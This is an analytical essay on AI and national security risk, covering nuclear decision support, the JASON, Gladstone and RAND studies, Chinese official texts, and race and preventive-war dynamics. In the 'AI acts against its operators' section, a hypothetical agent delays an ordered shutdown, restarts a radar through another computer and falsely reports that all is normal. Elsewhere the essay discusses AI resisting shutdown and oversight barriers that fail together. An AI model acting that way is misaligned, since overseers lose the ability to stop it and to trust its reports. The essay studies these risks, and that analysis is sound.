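The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform, to its staff in December 2025. Press reports of Claude's role in the Iran war suggest that language models already help plan conventional operations. Strategic Command has called AI integral to its work without saying which models it uses, or whether any of them is used to predict how an enemy would respond to a nuclear strike. No public document shows a language model advising a leader on nuclear use.

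The closest thing to an informed account comes from Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California. In September 2026 they wrote that policy still kept AI out of launch decisions, but that AI was entering the "sensing, warning, and decision-support layers" of nuclear command. Neither speaks for the government, and they gave no examples.

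### The 2026 survey of practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 policymakers, military planners and technical experts working in national security, mostly about the risks and benefits of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for it. Respondents were asked how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept. A majority thought the risk was already at or above the level they found acceptable. The respondents would not give priority to developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, and they leaned towards safety over speed.

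The survey's finding is close to the opposite of Hegseth's January strategy, which ranked slowness as the greater danger, and suggests that many people who work on these problems do not share the Pentagon's official preference. But the survey measures opinions, and the respondents have no more experience of an AI-driven nuclear crisis than anyone else. Shanahan and Reiner wrote that the organisers chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction, but a large sample does not prevent bias if worried people are more willing to answer.

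The respondents also agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Shanahan and Reiner add that the Pentagon's early AI failed where the data were worst, the testing was inadequate and the stakes were highest. A model advising leaders in a nuclear crisis would probably operate under all three conditions.

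## AI that escapes human control

In 2017 scientists advising the Pentagon dismissed fears that AI could threaten human existence, but in 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal raised that possibility. AI improved greatly in between, and official advisers became much more worried. But their warnings often combine several dangers that rest on different evidence.

### Why JASON dismissed the danger

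*Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a JASON study for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, reported that talk of AI as an existential threat seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists.

In June and July 2016 the group heard 17 speakers, mostly from universities and government research offices. One was Stuart Russell, who later wrote a book about the problem of controlling AI. Every briefing was unclassified, and nobody told the group about AI systems the Pentagon was developing.

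Their argument had four steps:

1. AI was advancing quickly because of deep learning, in which many layers of simple connected units learn from examples.
2. These advances helped with particular tasks, such as recognising faces, and did little for AGI.
3. The fears of people like Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk concerned AGI, a small research area with little to show for itself.
4. No machine could set its own long-term goals, and none was likely to do so soon.

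JASON reasonably warned against treating one impressive result as a sign of general ability, and games supplied some of the evidence. In 1997 the *New York Times* suggested that a computer able to beat a human Go champion would be approaching real intelligence. Google's AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016, but it did so with neural networks and a huge search through possible moves, and it could do nothing else.

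Several of the premises have since proved wrong. The most important was that deep learning and AGI were largely separate. The general-purpose models of 2026 are built with deep learning, and a single model can write software, discuss a photograph and carry out a long series of tasks.

JASON also found that deep learning depended on large collections of examples that people had labelled. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to label. The scientists described this method in a short passage on translation, but they did not foresee what it would do on a vast scale.

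JASON came close in another passage. In 2016, a computer could recognise the accordion in a photograph of a street musician, but it could not discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the musician's bag. JASON thought a big enough record of human behaviour might change this. The text of the internet turned out to be such a record, and current models handle questions like this easily.

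The premise about goals still partly holds. AI agents now pursue goals over many steps, but people usually assign those goals, and experts still disagree about whether a model can have its own.

JASON's reasoning also had a weakness that people could have noticed at the time. JASON relied on a panel of AI researchers who had found no "imminent threat to humankind" in a study of the years up to 2030. That finding is much narrower than a claim that the threat is imaginary. JASON also cited no survey of what most computer scientists thought.

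### What JASON got right

JASON's warning about reliability has held up better. A neural network may contain billions of numbers learned from data, and nobody can predict from them how it will respond to every possible input. In one experiment JASON described, a network identified a panda in an image with 57.7 per cent confidence. After researchers changed the image too slightly for a person to notice, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

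The Pentagon asked JASON whether anyone could verify that AI systems would do what their users wanted. JASON replied that the methods for this were immature. It recommended that the Pentagon help turn AI into an engineering discipline, and suggested building neural networks into larger systems in which other components supervise them.

The same scientists who dismissed the existential threat also explained why AI might be hard to control. They did not connect the two because they expected unreliable AI to remain a narrow tool. The difficulty of predicting a system's behaviour becomes much more serious once it can act on its own across many tasks.

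JASON also complained that the word "autonomy" has two meanings. It can mean following complicated rules automatically, as a missile does, or choosing one's own goals, as a person does. The distinction is useful because the autonomous boats in the strait between Northland and Southland caused a disaster by following their rules exactly, not through the kind of loss of control that people fear with AGI.

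Some readers overstated JASON's conclusion. A Federation of American Scientists summary of the study (2017) added that a robot revolt "may be permanently in the realm of fiction". The Defense Department was more cautious, telling Motherboard (*Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*) that it used JASON's work to complement its own assessments. Steven Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy for the federation, called JASON's reports "purely advisory" but often influential.

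### Gladstone AI's warning to the State Department

In October 2022, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation asked for bids to write a report that would help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, such as nuclear and biological weapons. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

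*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) draws on 13 months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, AI companies, cloud providers and safety organisations. The full report is 247 pages long.

#### The two dangers

The first danger is weaponisation, in which people use AI to carry out catastrophic attacks. For example, an AI system might design a biological weapon, or disable an electricity grid when someone types a short command. The attackers might not have to build the AI themselves. Harris and colleagues thought security at the leading companies was poor enough for a foreign government to steal a model.

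The other danger is losing control of an AI system so capable that nobody can contain it. This could happen even if the system is not hostile to anyone. According to a related Gladstone document quoted in Egan's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*, an AI might resist being turned off because it "cannot work to accomplish its goal" once it has been shut down.

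Harris and colleagues argued that competition makes both dangers worse. The company that reaches AGI first may collect most of the profits, so each company has a reason to spend on speed before safety. Governments could then enter a similar race. Harris and colleagues compared the possible effect on global security to the arrival of nuclear weapons, and warned of accidents, wars and escalation.

#### The proposals

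They wanted the government to start with temporary safeguards, use the time gained to build up its own expertise, then pass permanent laws and extend the rules to other countries. The plan had five parts:

| Aim | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Stabilise AI development within one to three years | An observatory to follow advanced AI, temporary safety rules, a task force to apply them, and controls on the supply of chips |
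| Prepare for emergencies | Training for officials, a list of warning signs and contingency plans |
| Improve the science | Public money for research on AI safety, and technical standards |
| Make the safeguards permanent | A federal agency that licenses AI development, with civil and criminal liability for harm |
| Extend them abroad | International law, an agency to verify compliance, and joint controls on AI chips |

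The most drastic idea was to make it a crime to train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power. As an example, Harris and colleagues suggested a limit just above the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They also wanted officials to consider banning the release of powerful models for anyone to download.

They chose a limit using a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch to match the best existing one. Their example aimed to keep it at 18 months for a copy of GPT-4, even under the worst assumptions. A government that discovered a dangerous ability in a leading model would then have about that long before others could reproduce it.

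The method depends on how much computing power a given ability requires, which keeps falling as programmers find more efficient techniques. Suppose Southland has enough chips to copy Northland's model in 18 months. If better software halves the computing required, Southland can do it in nine months with the same chips. Harris and colleagues acknowledged that this trend could eventually make limits on computing power impractical. They suggested that the new agency might block the publication of some efficiency research, but conceded that this could harm American companies and might not work.

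#### The evidence and the criticism

The report states on its first page that it does not represent the views of the State Department or the government. A department official repeated this to Egan. The department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to its list, so the public does not know whether the report served its original purpose.

Greg Allen of CSIS thought the government was extremely unlikely to forbid large training runs, and Congress has not done so. He also doubted that a ban on downloadable models would achieve much, because developers could move to Europe.

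The computer scientist David Bader saw a lot of hype in the report but also a good plan, according to *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Another critic in the same article attacked the premise, saying there was "no science" in existential risk.

Gladstone's published evidence was thin in places, though it would be too harsh to judge the whole field that way. In their executive summary, Harris and colleagues support the existence of catastrophic AI risks with their own earlier survey, a theoretical paper about machines that seek power, a social media post by a founder of Anthropic and Senate testimony by the company's chief executive. These sources are reasons to investigate, but they do not show that current AI systems are likely to escape control.

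Harris and colleagues also asked some experts at leading AI companies how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent. No such incident happened, but this is weak evidence against the estimates, since even a 20 per cent risk leaves an 80 per cent chance that nothing happens. The team considered the numbers informal and probably biased.

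People inside the companies know more about future models than outsiders do, and some told the team things they would not say in public. But worried employees may be more willing to talk, and companies can gain from making their technology sound powerful. Gladstone also sold AI briefings to the government, and one of the three authors left to start a political fundraising group for AI safety laws.

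Harris and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. They wrote that specialists should check their recommendations because some might be flawed. They also warned that early regulation could do harm if AGI arrived more slowly than companies predicted. They could not estimate how likely either danger was, and their plan is expensive if the risk is very small.

### RAND's comparison with other disasters

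The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to assess disasters that could set back or end human civilisation. RAND made the assessment at a research centre it runs for the department, and published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. Unlike Gladstone's team, RAND's researchers had to consider AI alongside five other hazards: nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets.

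The researchers did not produce a simple ranking of the risks from volcanoes, asteroids, nuclear war and AI. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often volcanoes and asteroids have caused great damage in the past, and human activity hardly changes those rates. Researchers can't estimate the rate of nuclear war this way, but they know how many weapons exist and roughly what each would do. For AI, they have neither a record of catastrophes nor agreement about what future systems will be able to do.

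RAND judged that human activity was increasing the risk from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. It treated AI largely as a hazard that could amplify the others, for instance by helping someone make a disease or by destabilising relations between nuclear powers. It also considered whether people could lose power directly to AI systems.

Treating AI as a multiplier of other risks makes sense for most of the dangers in official studies of war. A false warning from AI, for example, would do its damage through nuclear missiles, which would be just as destructive if a faulty chip had caused the alarm. Treating AI this way also prevents double counting. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and AI raises it to 1.5 per cent, a government could count the extra half a percentage point under "AI" or under "nuclear war", but counting it under both would overestimate the total.

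The method works less well for an AI system that acts against its operators, because no older hazard involves a system deciding to do that. A government could prepare well for pandemics and nuclear accidents and still have no office responsible for stopping such a system. Gladstone's founders said they ran into this problem in Washington before 2022, when officials agreed the risk was significant but thought another department should deal with it.

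### RAND's own studies of AGI and extinction

In 2025 RAND published two studies that it had started on its own initiative, without a government client. One of them, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examined three ways AI might kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate.

Vermeer and colleagues could not rule out AI causing human extinction, but they found that it would be extremely difficult to bring about. People are numerous, live almost everywhere and adapt to disasters. Even a war that used every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. To kill everyone, an AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, deceive or persuade people into helping it, and keep itself running after humans were gone.

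This usefully corrects some of the language around AI, but it offers little reassurance about war. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would still fall well short of extinction. An AI system could also cause such a war without meeting most of these conditions, since it would not need to intend the war or survive it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about evidence more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They separate the first failure from its spread, people's failure to stop it, and the failure to recover afterwards. Proof that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions supports only the first step, and doesn't show whether the damage would spread or whether anyone could repair it.

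The other RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, asked what AGI would mean for governments. The five problems are:

- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives one country a decisive military advantage
- slower shifts in power between countries
- help for people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems that act as agents in their own right
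- instability as countries race towards AGI.

Mitre and Predd pointed out that policies for one problem can make another worse. A government that hurries to get a wonder weapon first may frighten its rivals and have less time to make its own systems safe. Their list gives no likelihoods for the five problems, but it separates several dangers that Gladstone's team had discussed together.

### Chinese official texts

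China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the direction of the country's internet regulator, covers technical faults in AI, harm from its use, and wider effects on society. It includes the risks that AI could escape human control and that it could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework calls on developers to prevent loss of control and keep people in charge of important decisions.

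The framework is more authoritative than the articles by individual Chinese officers because a government body oversaw it. But it is guidance without the force of law, written mainly for civilian developers and users. It does not show how the PLA tests its AI or whether the PLA has given up any military project because of the danger.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

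The essay matters because the party does not publish such claims in *Qiushi* carelessly. It weakens the argument that only Western researchers take the danger seriously, and Chinese officials can cite it if they want to discuss the danger abroad. But it does not commit the government to anything. China also has a motive to support international rules that might slow an American lead, although it could also believe the warning.

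### Three different claims

Much of this writing moves quickly between three claims: that AI will act against its operators, that one state will gain a decisive lead through AI, and that a rival will attack to prevent such a lead. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), a Marine Corps University Press article, combines all three in one story. In 2030, an American AGI persuades the country's leaders that only it can stop a Chinese AGI, and they give it control of the nation's defences. Within hours, the Chinese AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and strikes first. The two systems destroy modern technology around the world.

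Each part of this vivid story needs its own support. Zweibelson wants military leaders to treat AGI as an "existential contest". That phrase could justify either racing to build it or slowing down, and the right policy depends heavily on which of the claims is true.

| Claim | What has to happen | What a government that believes it would want |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts against its operators | The system pursues an unwanted goal and nobody can stop it. | More testing, less access for the AI, and perhaps slower progress |
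| One state gains a decisive lead | It turns better AI into military dominance before rivals catch up. | Faster progress and better protection of secrets |
| A rival attacks to prevent the lead | The rival expects to be dominated and thinks force will help. | Reassurance, and ways for each side to check what the other is doing |

#### An AI acts against its operators

Suppose Southland puts an AI agent in charge of its radar network and rewards it for keeping the radars running. Southland's officers order a shutdown for maintenance. The agent has learned that shutdowns lower its score, so it delays the shutdown, restarts a radar through another computer and reports that everything is normal. It could do this without being conscious or hostile.

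Avoiding shutdown does help with almost any goal that takes time to achieve, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. A well-trained system might value obedience more than its score, and an agent that cannot reach a second computer cannot use it to restart the radar.

JASON's work on reliability supports the fear that training will sometimes fail without anyone noticing. The evidence is weaker for the later steps, in which the agent defeats monitoring, gains control of something very destructive and keeps people from recovering. Several barriers would have to fail, but their failures may not be independent. If each of four barriers independently fails one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If Southland uses the same AI model to test the agent, watch it and guard the network, one fault in that model could defeat three barriers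 together, and the chance of all four failing would be closer to one in 100.

This danger can also lead to war between states before humans permanently lose control. If Southland's AI agent switched on targeting radars against orders, Northland would see only that Southland had prepared to fire. Southland's leaders could truthfully say they had not ordered it, but Northland would have little reason to believe them.

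#### A state gains a decisive lead

AI that does AI research could create a decisive lead, because better AI speeds up the research, which produces still better AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages may already be visible, because AI agents now do much of the programming in the field. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts have since moved their estimates earlier.

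The faster AI improves, the bigger the advantage a country gets from the same lead in time. Suppose Northland is six months ahead of Southland. If AI doubles in ability every two years, Northland's system is about 19 per cent more capable than Southland's. If AI doubles in ability every month, Northland's system is 64 times as capable.

Even then, Northland has to turn its advantage into military power. It might want AI to find Southland's submarines or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. Both would require factories, satellites and tests, which cannot all progress as quickly as software. If they take two years, Southland has two years to steal the model, develop its own or build decoys.

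Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could overcome a determined opponent's countermeasures. Others think spies would soon end any lead. These objections depend on rivals having time to react, so they are strong while progress is gradual but would be weaker against an advantage that needed little construction, such as a cyber attack on Southland's command network.

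Official advice in the United States has nevertheless leaned towards racing. In 2024 the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Congress has not set up such a programme, but Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also treats military AI as a race.

China may not be racing to build AGI. Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarises a panel of experts who thought Chinese policy puts more weight on spreading existing AI through industry than on reaching AGI first. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear set on building superintelligence. Banks's questions to the Pentagon about secret Chinese data centres were therefore sensible. If China is not already racing, an American sprint could start a race instead of winning one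 already under way.

A decisive lead also depends on controlling the AI. If Northland's AI is 64 times better than Southland's but does not obey Northland, Northland's government does not hold that lead. A state that cuts safety work to finish first could therefore lose the advantage it was racing for. Gladstone's team and Rendall and colleagues both worry about this, and it is the main reason to consider speed and safety together.

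#### A rival attacks to prevent the lead

Historians since Thucydides have blamed wars on changes in the balance of power. Fear of AGI would fit this pattern, because Southland may believe it will never again be as able to resist Northland as it is today.

A simplified calculation shows what Southland would have to believe. An attack makes sense only if

chance of a decisive lead × chance that the attack prevents it × harm from being dominated > harm from the war

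Suppose Southland thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a lead, and that an attack would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. The attack would then reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile only if Southland considered domination more than five times as bad as the war. Hardly anything could be five times as bad as a nuclear war, so a deliberate nuclear attack looks irrational even to a frightened government.

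Sabotage is more tempting. If Southland can damage Northland's data centres with a cyber attack, and sees only a 10 per cent chance that this leads to nuclear war, it needs to consider domination just over half as bad as nuclear war for the attack to seem worthwhile, and some governments might. The danger is therefore most likely to take the form of a limited attack that its planners expect not to escalate.

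The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, until the first Soviet test in 1949. This partial precedent suggests that leaders are slower to start preventive wars than the theory predicts. But American leaders did not expect a Soviet bomb to end their ability to defend themselves, whereas some people expect a rival's superintelligence to do so.

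Mistaken beliefs make all of this worse, as they did with Southland's fears for its submarines. Rendall and colleagues note that tests of AI models often measure ability badly, so Southland might put the chance of a decisive lead at 80 per cent when it is really 5 per cent.

AI might also ease these fears. For instance, economic growth from AI could leave countries with less to fight over. The political scientist Sarah Kreps has argued that faster progress towards AGI could improve strategic stability by giving leaders clearer information. That would require both sides to have similar systems and trust their output, but a race is likely to leave one side behind.
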